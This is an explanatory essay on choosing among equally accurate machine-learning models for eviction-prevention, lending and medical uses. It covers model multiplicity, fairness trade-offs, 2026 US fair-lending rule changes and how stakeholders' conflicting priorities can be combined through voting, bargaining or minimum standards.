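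Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a conflict ratio for each person, which is the number of models on the minority side divided by the total number of models. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. They also count the people whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.4 separates an even split from a single dissenting model, and only C and E, or 20 per cent of the people, exceed it.

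The accuracy of two models limits how often they can disagree. When they give different yes-or-no answers about someone, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Models W and Y each give the wrong answer for 20 per cent of the tenants, and they disagree about 40 per cent, the maximum for those error rates.

### Where the differences come from

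Analysts make many decisions before they have a model, including how to clean the data, which algorithm and settings to use, and when to stop training. Training also uses random numbers, which depend on a starting value called the seed. Frohnapfel and colleagues separate the differences between models into those that come from the data and those that come from settings and seeds. They find that analysts who vary only the settings and seeds miss much of the disagreement.

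Researchers first created a dataset in which half the cases came from a region where the two outcomes were so thoroughly mixed that no model could tell them apart. A good sample of models should split evenly on those cases. But 10,000 decision trees trained on the same 8,000 cases made similar predictions even in the mixed region, while just 200 trees, each trained on its own random resample of 800 cases, revealed most of the conflict between models. The same pattern appeared in American survey data on employment. The researchers trained 253 trees in each of several ways, and training them all on one fixed sample revealed the fewest people with conflicting predictions.

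An institution that retrains its model only with new random seeds may tell people that their results are stable when a slightly different training sample would have reversed them. A critic can ask the institution to justify its procedure, but not the role of chance in the outcomes it recorded, which George and colleagues treat as a separate source of arbitrariness.

### Choosing a fairer model at little cost

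Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued in a 2022 paper that when several models are equally accurate, an institution can choose one for its fairness or interpretability without giving up accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) traces the case for using this freedom to that paper. The search for a simple model in the Rashomon set, described in the previous section, relies on the same idea.

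The argument shows that a fairer model may exist, but whether one does depends on the programme. In Johnson County, no model in a large grid was equitable until the researchers adjusted its thresholds. Samad and colleagues report a more encouraging result from an earlier project of theirs, which applied a fairness method to mortgage models during training. The method reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13 per cent and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20 per cent, without making the system less accurate.

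Their 2025 study tests an approach that takes fewer resources. Most searches for a fairer model try many settings of one algorithm, which they call a vertical search. They propose starting with a horizontal search, which compares different kinds of algorithm. Using American mortgage applications from 2021, they trained models with five kinds of algorithm and measured the gaps between white and Black applicants.

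| Algorithm | Gap in equal opportunity | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 points | 10 points | 18 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 points | 4 points | 19 points |
| Decision tree | 11 points | 17 points | 14 points |
| Naive Bayes | 14 points | 5 points | 18 points |
| Random forest | 24 points | 43 points | 3 points |

Equal opportunity here means that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval whatever their race. The random forest had the largest gaps on the first two measures and the smallest on the third, while nearest neighbours had the smallest gaps on the first two and the largest on the third. A lender therefore can't identify the less discriminatory algorithm until it has decided which gap matters, as the impossibility results suggest. The numbers need some care because a further column, which should average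 two of these gaps according to the study's own formula, repeats the first instead.

The study then simulated a single lender with $1 billion to lend. The random forest without race as an input produced the highest expected value of loans but refused more Black applicants. Naive Bayes with race as an input refused the fewest. An American lender could not simply adopt that model, because basing credit decisions on race is intentional discrimination.

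The simulation provides little evidence about profits because the data did not show who repaid. Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved loan would be repaid and every refused one would have defaulted. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with past lenders, and a model counts as correct when it copies an unjust refusal. Accuracy also differed among the five algorithms; random forest was the most accurate and naive Bayes the least. The study is good evidence that the kind of algorithm affects disparity, but weak evidence that a lender can reduce disparity without losing accuracy or profit.

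### When the less fair model needs a justification

Suppose the city's analysts find Model 8, whose list of 200 includes 118 tenants in need, 74 from the north and 44 from the south. Its precision is 59 per cent, against 60 per cent for Model 1, and its recall ratio is 0.89, against 0.5. With a list of this size, the one-point difference in precision could easily be due to chance. If the two models also cost the same and are equally stable and easy to understand, the city would struggle to justify keeping Model 1.

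If the two models were exactly equally precise, anyone who valued parity at all would have to prefer Model 8. When their precision is only similar, someone has to decide how large a loss still counts as similar. A loss of two tenants out of 120 seems an easy case. Model 2 reaches ten fewer tenants than Model 1, so choosing between them involves the familiar trade-off between precision and parity, and having many models to choose from doesn't settle it.

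American law has a version of this argument in disparate-impact claims, where people challenge a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group. The institution can answer that the practice serves a legitimate need, and the challengers can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would serve it as well. According to Samad and colleagues, Black and co-authors argued in 2024 that lenders must search for such alternatives to avoid liability. This makes practical sense because applicants don't have the lender's data and could rarely find the alternative themselves.

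Samad and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Gillis and co-authors that uses optimisation to find the least discriminatory linear model (one based on a weighted sum of the inputs) that still meets a lender's business requirements. The method either returns such a model or establishes that none meets the stated conditions, which most searches cannot do. However, a negative result applies only to linear models and to the data and requirements that the lender supplied, so a decision tree might still do better.

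Most searches only sample the possible models. If 1 per cent of the models a procedure produces were fairer and similarly accurate, the chance that 300 independent attempts would find none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A lender that has made 300 attempts without finding one can therefore conclude that such models are probably rarer than one in a hundred under that procedure, but another procedure or better data might still produce one.

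The model with the best recall ratio out of hundreds owes its ratio partly to luck, so a lender should test it on later data. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can write down a list of applicants with perfect precision and perfect parity, so the obligation must cover only models that the institution could have found beforehand with reasonable effort.

According to Samad and colleagues, Laufer and co-authors argued in 2025 that what counts as a less discriminatory algorithm depends on competing objectives, including usefulness to the business and tolerance for risk. Because the space of possible models is vast, they propose limiting the search by time and resources. They also show that a lender can consider both its own interests and its customers' if it includes them from the start. The limits on the search are sensible, though a court would still have to decide how much searching was enough.

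### The law in late 2026

For almost fifty years, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised disparate-impact claims under an "effects test". In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test and said the Act does not allow such claims. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

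In the official text of its rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reasons that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose wording refers to the effects of an action, and that this Act has no such wording. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report saying that courts may look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this Act allows disparate-impact claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the CFPB's proposal opposed it.

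The CFPB also worries that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider race and other prohibited characteristics when they design their policies. This concern applies directly to the search for fairer models, because a lender that compares finished models by their racial disparities considers race, even though it then applies the same model to everybody.

Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that the rule doesn't affect state laws or the Fair Housing Act, and that using a proxy for race still counts as intentional discrimination. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. Federal enforcement has weakened, however. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.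 A mortgage lender still has a federal legal reason to look for a fairer model, but a credit card company may have one only under state law.

Lenders also have less freedom to pursue equity through special credit programmes. According to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

A court could still reverse these changes. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn them, according to a press release from their lawyers (Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit, according to a Law360 headline (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*), and no ruling seems to have followed.

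The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which can include those used in education, hiring and essential services, to reach a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose. Providers must document that accuracy for the authorities and for the institutions that use the systems. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that the documentation has to cover accuracy for "specific persons". They propose that providers give each institution a tool that calculates the conflict ratio of anyone the system assesses.

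They acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act now requires of institutions. It may also go beyond what the Act requires of providers, because the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", and a provider could argue that figures for groups are enough. The timetable is also a difficulty, because the Act originally set dates in August 2026 and August 2027 for most of its high-risk rules, but the European Commission then proposed amendments. Institutions therefore need to check which provisions apply to them.

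### A refusal that another model would have reversed

In the ten-person example, C is in need, and two of the four equally accurate models list C. If the city adopts Model X, C gets no visit, and nothing about C's circumstances explains why the city chose X over W.

Equally accurate models can give many people different predictions. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks to classify medical images. In the main experiment, they trained 50 networks for each combination of five kinds of image and four network designs. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Networks of one design disagreed on 1.2 per cent of the blood cell images, while networks of another disagreed on 50 per cent of the breast ultrasounds, which came from a much smaller dataset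 with 546 training images.

Lockfisch and colleagues consider nearly all of these networks equally valid because their confidence intervals for accuracy overlapped. This standard is lenient, since accuracy in one ultrasound group varied by up to 16 per cent, and the intervals overlapped mainly because the test set had only 156 images. They also ran a stricter test, which checks whether two networks make mistakes on the same images. In one group of abdominal scan networks, it distinguished the best network from all but 12 per cent of the others. The best of 50 networks owes part of its lead to luck, but some patients who would have received a different diagnosis from another network would probably have received it from a worse one.

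The tolerance raises the same problem. Frohnapfel and colleagues set it at ten percentage points, so in the employment data a tree with 68 per cent accuracy counted as comparable to the best, which had almost 78 per cent. Someone refused by a good model has little reason to complain if only a much worse model would have accepted them.

A more basic objection is that anyone could make this complaint. George and colleagues observe that it is often trivial to build a model that matches an existing one for everyone except a single person, so any refused applicant could point to some near-equal model that would have accepted them. The complaint has force only if a good share of the models from a reasonable training procedure would have accepted the applicant. The conflict ratio measures that share. C can make the complaint with this support, but H cannot, because none of the four models lists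 H.

Even C is not entitled to a visit. A gets one of the four places under every model, which leaves three for the six tenants on whom the models disagree. But C can reasonably object that a random seed may have decided whether C got a visit. According to Lockfisch and colleagues, the philosophers Creel and Hellman hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless some other right requires better grounds. Samad and colleagues add that, for Creel and Hellman, arbitrariness becomes a serious concern when so many institutions use the same system that it shuts people out everywhere. On this view, C's complaint against one city is fairly weak, but it would be stronger against a credit score that most lenders use. Lockfisch and colleagues think such a complaint is strong in medicine, where patients arguably have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment.

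### Abstaining, averaging, drawing lots and giving reasons

An institution can let the models decide only the cases on which they agree and send the rest to staff. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this with groups of two, five and ten networks that gave an answer only when they were unanimous. The groups generally agreed with each other more than single networks did, and their answers were more often correct, but they left some images unanswered. They also could not catch mistakes that all the networks shared, which were common on the chest X-rays.

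Requiring unanimity becomes very strict as the number of models grows. If 90 per cent of possible models would list a tenant, two models drawn at random agree about that tenant 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but ten are unanimous only 35 per cent of the time. Abstaining when models disagree also leaves places unfilled. In the example, the models agree only on A, H, I and J, so caseworkers, who may be no more consistent than the models, would have to choose three of the other six tenants. George and colleagues find that predictions are often less stable for some groups than for others, so those groups would wait for a human decision more often. They suggest collecting more data where predictions are unstable, which addresses the cause but takes time.

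More accurate models can also agree with each other more often. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network on retinal scans, accuracy rose from 86.7 to 91.1 per cent, and the share of scans on which all 50 networks agreed rose by about ten percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and hardly any more consistent.

Averaging the models gives every tenant an answer. If the city ranks tenants by how many models list them, A comes first, B and D follow, and C and E tie for the last place on the list. The list is perfect if C gets that place, and as good as any single model's if E does. The result depends much less on one seed, but it still depends on which models the city includes, since a fifth model could break the tie either way. A caseworker also cannot work through an average of 50 models by hand.

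The city could instead draw one of the four models at random. Each tenant's chance of a visit would then equal the share of models that list them: 100 per cent for A, 75 per cent for B and D, 50 per cent for C and E, and 25 per cent for F and G. On average the list would include three tenants in need (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5), the same as under any single model. Training one model with an arbitrary seed is already a kind of lottery, but the city holds it only once, unannounced, and keeps the result until the next retraining. An open draw for each new list would at least distribute the luck more evenly among tenants.

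Lotteries suit scarce goods, where somebody has to go without, but one patient's correct diagnosis doesn't use up another's. When models disagree about a diagnosis, the hospital has reason to order another test or ask a specialist, so abstaining makes more sense there than drawing lots.

The institution can also give reasons. The city could tell C that it chose Model X because that model had the best recall ratio among those of similar precision. C might accept this, although the reason concerns the model and not C. An explanation of C's own score depends on which model the city chose, since a truthful explanation of one model may be false of another that reaches the same decision. Samad and colleagues cite research on two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for everyone in the data, although one relied on gender and the other on income and tax history.

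For a programme like the city's, averaging the models seems the best starting point, with caseworkers or an open draw settling the last few places. The programme should also tell people near the cut-off that the models disagreed about them, because knowing this gives them a reason to ask for a review.

### Commitments and records

When several models are almost equally accurate, an interested party can choose one that serves its own ends, as Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Multiplicity*. Even an honest institution will find it hard to prove that it chose fairly if it kept only the model it selected.

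One safeguard is to commit to a procedure in advance. Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, already common in clinical trials, in which analysts file their plan before they begin, including how they will search for models. They also cite Kroll's proposal that developers commit to their procedure before any training or evaluation, and suggest that institutions commit to using public models with fixed version numbers.

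In such a plan, the city would specify the cohort, the test dates, the algorithms and settings, and the number of models to train. It would also specify its measure of equity and how large a difference in precision it will treat as a tie. To prevent anyone from choosing a seed for its results, the city could take the seed from a public lottery drawn after it files the plan.

Officials can leave the selection rule out of the plan and file it after they have seen some candidate models, as long as they do so before the final test. If they change the measure of equity at that stage, they should record the change and the reason.

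The record should cover the rejected models as well as the chosen one. For each model, it should include the data, settings, seed, results on every objective and, if the model was rejected, the reason. Triage already stores the results of every model it trains, so most of this requires little beyond storage. With this record, a reviewer can check whether a fairer model was available, and the city can tell C how many of its near-equal models would have listed them.

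Keeping records also gives lenders a reason not to look for fairer models. A lender that finds a fairer model and doesn't use it has created evidence against itself, while one that never looked can say it knew of no alternative. A legal duty to search removes the advantage of not looking. Lenders now seem to have no such duty for much American consumer credit, so those that keep the best records take the greatest legal risk under the laws that still apply.

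## Whose priorities decide, and can they be combined?

De Unánue and Sobrino want data scientists to lay out the possible models and want stakeholders to choose among them. This division of work makes sense because an analyst has no special authority to decide how many northern tenants should go without a visit so that more southern tenants can have one. But the stakeholders in the eviction programme include managers, caseworkers, landlords, taxpayers and the tenants themselves, and one group's favourite model may be another's least favourite. Somebody has to decide who takes part in the choice and how to combine their priorities into one decision.

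### Who takes part

People can have a claim on how a model behaves without having authority over it. The programme's managers have legal authority and answer for the budget. Caseworkers know things that no record contains, such as which tenants won't open the door. Tenants have the most to lose from a mistake but are usually in no position to object. In Los Angeles, researchers asked the City Attorney's Office to choose between equal and proportional recall, and in El Salvador the education ministry said which disparities worried it. A public body's mandate is a good reason to let it decide, but a weaker one when the people the model scores are too few or too poor to have much influence over the officials in charge.

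Asking the people the models score wouldn't produce a single answer either. A northern tenant in need is more likely to get a visit under Model 1, and a southern tenant under Model 2. Children in foster care can't easily speak for themselves, so advocates speak for them, and someone has to choose those advocates.

Analysts also have more influence than the division of work suggests, because they decide which measures to show. If their table omits recall among disabled tenants, nobody will choose a model on that basis. A table of trained models also leaves out the option of using none of them, which the people affected sometimes prefer. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, opposed a welfare-fraud model outright.

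### What people say they want

Several research groups have surveyed people about their priorities. In 2022, researchers randomly assigned 739 crowdsourced participants to four stakeholder roles and asked each person to rank five models by the measures that mattered in that role. Each group's priorities fitted its role, and telling participants about the other three stakeholders made no difference to their rankings. But the participants were playing a part, so the results mostly show what people imagine a role requires. Reading about other stakeholders is also much less demanding than having to answer them in person.

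Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, grouped people by their answers instead of by assigned roles. They showed 837 Americans the records of ten job applicants with predictions from two invented hiring models, asked which model was better, and repeated this 20 times with different predictions. They estimated how much weight each person gave to seven measures, four of performance and three of fairness, from their choices, then sorted people with similar weights into five clusters.

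The two largest clusters, with 745 people between them (89 per cent), neither clearly favoured nor opposed any fairness measure. They differed on performance, with one favouring precision and the other specificity, the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the model correctly predicts will not be hired. The other 92 people had clear views on fairness but disagreed. A cluster of 41 wanted Black and white applicants who had actually been hired to have equal chances of a correct prediction, and gave little weight to equal rates of predicted hiring overall. A cluster of 22 had the opposite priorities. The remaining 29 gave low weight to two of the fairness measures and had no clear view on the third.

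Averaging everyone's weights would therefore leave fairness with almost no weight. Yokota and Nakao warn that this kind of averaging can marginalise minorities. Their estimates need caution, though, because twenty either-or choices are very few from which to estimate seven weights, especially when the two models differed on only two applicants each time. Some people in the large clusters may have cared about fairness without the method detecting it. The sample was also unusual, since 89 per cent of participants were white, two-thirds were men, and 95 per cent said they had helped develop a machine learning model.

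The study suggests that an institution can't find representatives by demographic group alone. Membership in the two big clusters had almost no relation to age, sex, race or politics, so a demographically representative panel could still have no one with a minority view about models.

### Choices made before there is a model

By the time officials compare finished models, analysts have already made many decisions about the data. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked the public about these earlier decisions. They recruited 517 people through a music-themed website, using a game about spotting AI-generated songs as the incentive. Their example was a model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance.

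Participants faced up to eight decisions. Four concerned the model: which racial and ethnic groups to leave out of the training data, whether to use race and sex as inputs, how to group incomes, and whether to use a simple or a complex model. The other four concerned how to evaluate it, including which kind of error to compare between groups. The options for the model alone give

511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352

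possible models. Nearly all of that number comes from the 511 ways of including some or all of nine racial and ethnic groups. If the public insists on keeping every group in the data, only 32 models remain.

Simson and colleagues cite a review in which 38 of 59 studies using the COMPAS data had left groups out. They conclude that participants' choices can be better than common practice among professionals, and that institutions can use public input to remove options that a wide majority finds unacceptable. This seems a sensible use of a large, loosely informed group, since ruling options out is much less demanding than picking the best one. For each decision, fewer than 10 per cent of participants said they didn't understand it, although many skipped questions or preferred not to answer. Participants also came from all over the world, so few were likely to be among the low-income Americans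 whom such a model would score.

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, propose that stakeholders assign weights to accuracy and to eight measures of fairness. The eight measures come from three choices: whether to compare similar individuals or whole groups, whether to treat existing differences between groups as legitimate or as the result of systemic disadvantage, and whether to cover everybody or only people who truly qualify. Each measure is a ratio in which 1 means parity, which makes the measures easier for non-specialists to compare. They show on four public datasets how changing the weights changes the trade-offs, and use two case studies, one on judicial decisions and one on health care, to illustrate how stakeholders could apply the framework.

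The eight measures show that people who disagree about fairness may disagree about society rather than statistics. But the weights can only record a compromise the parties have reached some other way. Some of the measures also depend on a prior choice of "fair" features, which are those that can legitimately distinguish two people. For credit, these might be assets and credit score. Someone who thinks past discrimination has shaped credit scores would reject that list before any discussion of weights.

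### Do people repeat their own choices?

Surveys of priorities usually ask each question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people some of the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Most pairs were new each time, but six appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

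When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people almost always repeated their own answer (over 99 per cent of the time in the larger study). On controversial pairs, they gave a different answer from their usual one about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. These changes were probably not slips, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

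Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that 6 to 20 per cent of answers changed, depending on the pair of patients. Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less steady when the facts were evenly divided. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer facts, while others varied without any pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but that no one can tell the two apart from a record of choices alone.

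Changeable answers are a problem for an institution choosing among undominated models, because all of its comparisons are hard. If three officials prefer one model to another by two votes to one, and each independently has a 15 per cent chance of answering differently next week, a second vote would reverse the decision about 24 per cent of the time. Real officials would probably change their answers less often than survey participants, since they would have longer to think and would have to give reasons. Asking them twice, some days apart, would still be a simple precaution.

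People may agree more than these hard cases suggest. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) used similar kidney data to train models that predict people's choices between patients. In one dataset, a single model for everyone was right about 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 91.9 per cent for separate models of each person. Most of the pairs were random, so one patient often had a clearly stronger case. Discarding dominated models removes the comparisons people agree on most easily and leaves stakeholders with the ones they disagree about.

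### A menu for a child-welfare agency

*A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) describes how an agency might put such a choice to its stakeholders. In its example, the agency wants to prevent children in foster homes from having to move. A support programme has room for 100 referrals, so on the first of each month a model would list the 100 children most likely to move within six months. Caseworkers would then decide whom to refer.

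The analysts would train a large grid of models and test them on later data, as described earlier. Chor and colleagues think it is generally too difficult to weigh accuracy, fairness and interpretability against each other numerically. They would instead show stakeholders how fair the most accurate model is, how accurate the fairest is, and which models fall between the two. Stakeholders would then say which trade-offs they find more acceptable.

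Talking to different groups can also reveal that everyone is measuring the wrong thing. Caseworkers might worry that the list will undermine their discretion. An agency that judged itself only by stability could delay moving a child out of a harmful foster home. Comparing precision and recall would not reveal this problem, because every model in the grid predicts the same outcome.

Chor and colleagues want children and families to comment on the project at the start, with support from advocacy organisations. But when the agency builds and selects a model, they say engagement with families should focus on explaining how the model produces its list and what being on the list means. The agency and its experts review the technical specifications. So although the proposal calls for all stakeholders' views on fairness, it gives families a clearer right to information than to a share in the decision.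 The proposal includes a worked example but does not report how real caseworkers and administrators chose.

### Priorities before models, or models before priorities?

In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) recommend that stakeholders state their preferences before an algorithm finds the best policy. Their example is free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients, so their rides cost more. Using records of 22,283 cases, and assuming that everyone who gets a ride appears in court, they estimated that an $80,000 budget spent purely to maximise appearances would provide an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

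A policymaker who dislikes this gap can include it in the objective. In their simulation, the value of a policy is

appearance rate − λ × (sum over groups of the gap between the group's average spending and the overall average).

The number λ sets how much the gaps matter. At λ = 0.004, a gap of $1 for one group counts as much as a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the appearance rate.

Stating priorities before seeing the models makes rationalisation harder. A manager who already knows that Model A gives the best headline figure can usually find a principle that favours it, and an official from the north can start arguing for total numbers reached because that helps the north. Someone who has committed to a principle beforehand has to follow it or explain the change. Stating priorities first also suits new programmes, which have no records and therefore no finished models to show anybody.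 Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe an experiment that learns who benefits from a ride while it is already giving out rides, and it needs a stated objective to direct it.

But λ is a weight like those discussed earlier, and people would have to set it before seeing its effects. Under one of the learning methods, spending on each Vietnamese client was $3.36 below average with λ at zero and $2.21 below average with λ at 0.004.

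In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) argue for examining the available trade-offs before choosing among them. They separate a lender's profit from the welfare of applicants and from the judgement of a social planner, who assesses how welfare is divided between groups. On a German credit dataset, they plotted the best combinations of profit and fairness under two definitions of fairness. If fairness means making the worst-off group as well off as possible, the lender can keep about 98 per cent of its maximum profit. If it means making the groups equally well off, full equality leaves the lender with less than 75 per cent. A board that voted for "equality" before seeing these results, thinking the two definitions were much the same, would have committed itself to giving up far more profit than it expected.

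Looking first still requires some prior choices. Before drawing the plot, Gupta and colleagues had to put numbers on how much a loan helps an applicant and how much a refusal hurts. They say these numbers are not moral recommendations and that the general pattern doesn't depend on them, but a lender choosing one point on the plot would still be relying on them. The plot can also be wrong about what is achievable. On a hospital dataset, with fairness defined as equality, the best policies with a shared rule for all groups covered 97 per cent of the range between the worst and best results on the training data, but only 16 per cent on new data. The plot therefore needs testing on held-back data, as a chosen model does.

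Someone must still choose among the options a plot shows. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a similar plot to show a bank's stakeholders which decision rules are profitable and how each affects women and men, but acknowledges that it offers "no principled solution" for finding the right trade-off.

The two approaches are closer in practice than in theory. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 Americans about a hypothetical county where Black residents live farther from the courthouse, and showed them a graphic of the available options and their results. The vast majority were willing to give up some court appearances so that more rides went to Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, though views varied widely within each party. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also suggest inferring λ from people's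 choices between realistic outcomes. Stakeholders would state their priorities before the final optimisation, but only after seeing what those priorities imply.

A plan filed in advance, like the one in the previous section, keeps most of the protection against rationalisation while still letting officials see the trade-offs before deciding. They could also list in it what they would refuse under any circumstances, and then view the trade-offs with the districts labelled only "one" and "two". Hiding the names makes favouritism harder, but it also hides the districts' history, so officials who think the city owes the south something for past neglect would have to say so in advance.

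### Three groups and no majority winner

Suppose every group now has clear and stable priorities, and the city has narrowed the five candidates compared earlier down to three: A (the most precise), E (the closest to parity) and C (in between on both). A has 400 inputs, C has 12 and E has eight. Managers, tenants' advocates and caseworkers have one vote each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
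|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | A | C | E |
| Advocates | E | A | C |
| Caseworkers | C | E | A |

The managers rank by precision. The advocates want near-parity or, if they can't have it, a list that reaches as many people in need as possible. The caseworkers want a model they can explain, as long as it doesn't lose too much precision.

Managers and advocates prefer A to C, so A wins that vote two to one. Managers and caseworkers prefer C to E, and advocates and caseworkers prefer E to A. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. Whichever model the city adopts, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

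The order of voting then decides the result, so a chair who knows the rankings can pick the winner by writing the agenda. If the chair puts A against C first and then the winner of that vote against E, the city gets E. Starting with C against E gives A, and starting with E against A gives C.

Cycles like this need not be common. If three people ranked three models at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 6 per cent) would produce a cycle. Cycles can't occur among three voters if everyone sees the models as lying along one line, such as from most precise to most equal, and prefers models nearer their own favourite. Advocates who thought this way would place the models in the order E, C, A, and C would beat both others. A choice between only two objectives can often be laid out along one line like this. Adding interpretability, stability and cost gives people more reasons to rank the middle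 option last, so the more objectives an institution takes seriously, the less it can rely on a majority to settle the choice.

### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that every rule has a serious defect. Suppose at least two people rank at least three options, and a rule turns their rankings into one group ranking that is always complete and transitive. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

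- **Any rankings allowed.** The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- **Independence.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator.** Nobody's preferences prevail regardless of what everyone else wants.

Majority voting meets all four of Arrow's conditions, but it doesn't produce a transitive ranking when majority preferences form a cycle. Cycles don't arise if everyone places the models along the same line and likes a model less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Assuming this means giving up the condition that people may rank the models in any order. An institution can't ensure that its stakeholders think this way, although discussion might bring them closer to it.

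Giving points for rank violates independence. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, A, C and E tie on three points each. Now suppose the analysts forget to remove Model D, which is worse than C in every respect. The managers rank D third, just above E, the caseworkers rank it third, just above A, and the advocates rank it last. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, C gets six points, A and E get five each, and D gets two. C wins only because the list includes D, which nobody would choose.

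The average of people's scores or weights depends on how strongly they feel about the options as well as how they rank them. Suppose each group gives its favourite model a score of 1 and current practice a score of 0.

| | Managers | Advocates | Caseworkers | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| E | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.45 |

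E has the highest sum. Adding the scores also gives up independence, because the result can change even when nobody's ranking does. If the managers report 0.2 for E instead of 0.5, C wins by 2.2 to 2.1. They prefer C to E, so they have a reason to report the lower score. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to a caseworker as to a tenant, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether it does.

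In *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei automate this kind of compromise. Their system learns how much each stakeholder values each combination of action and outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tries several formulas for combining the values. It then picks the formula that does best on measures the user chooses. They assume that stakeholders report honestly. The scheme makes compromises explicit, but whoever chooses and weights the measures still has a large influence on which compromise wins. The system also scales each measure from the worst formula tried to the best, so adding another formula can change how the existing ones compare.

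In John Nash's bargaining solution, the groups choose the option with the largest product of gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. Here that fallback is present practice, and E wins with 0.45. Multiplying avoids comparing one group's points with another's, because doubling all of one group's scores doubles every product and leaves the winner unchanged. But this method too gives up independence, and it favors groups that can manage without a deal. Suppose the managers value present practice at 0.4 on their own scale. Their gains fall to 0.6 for A, 0.4 for C and 0.1 for E, and the products become 0.06, 0.16 and 0.09. C now wins because the managers have less to lose from deadlock, an advantage that tenants facing eviction rarely have.

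Vetoes and minimum standards rule models out without producing a complete ranking. The advocates might insist on a recall ratio of at least 0.75, the caseworkers on no more than 60 inputs and the managers on precision of at least 0.70. Only C meets all three standards. If the advocates insist on 0.9 instead, no model passes and the rule can't select one. Present practice then continues by default, which suits whoever benefits from it. Minimum standards are still the best protection for a small group, because a majority's preferences can't outweigh them as they can in an average. The 22 people in Yokota and Nakao's study who wanted equal rates of predicted hiring would barely affect an average, but an institution could adopt their concern as a minimum standard.

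The last way around Arrow's theorem is to let one person or office decide. This gives up the condition against a dictator, but a dictator in Arrow's sense can be an elected housing commissioner who listens to everybody, publishes reasons and can lose office over the decision. The theorem covers only rankings, so it makes no distinction between such a commissioner and a tyrant. A commissioner who only tried to add up other people's rankings would face the same difficulties as a voting rule, so the commissioner has to use their own judgement, even about models they personally find incomparable.

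For a city, the most defensible arrangement seems to be a commissioner who has a mandate to decide but must meet minimum standards. The commissioner can break a cycle, which a committee may be unable to do, and the standards limit how badly any one group can fare. The affected groups should negotiate the standards, because a commissioner who sets them alone is bound only by personal preferences.

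### Consultation without influence

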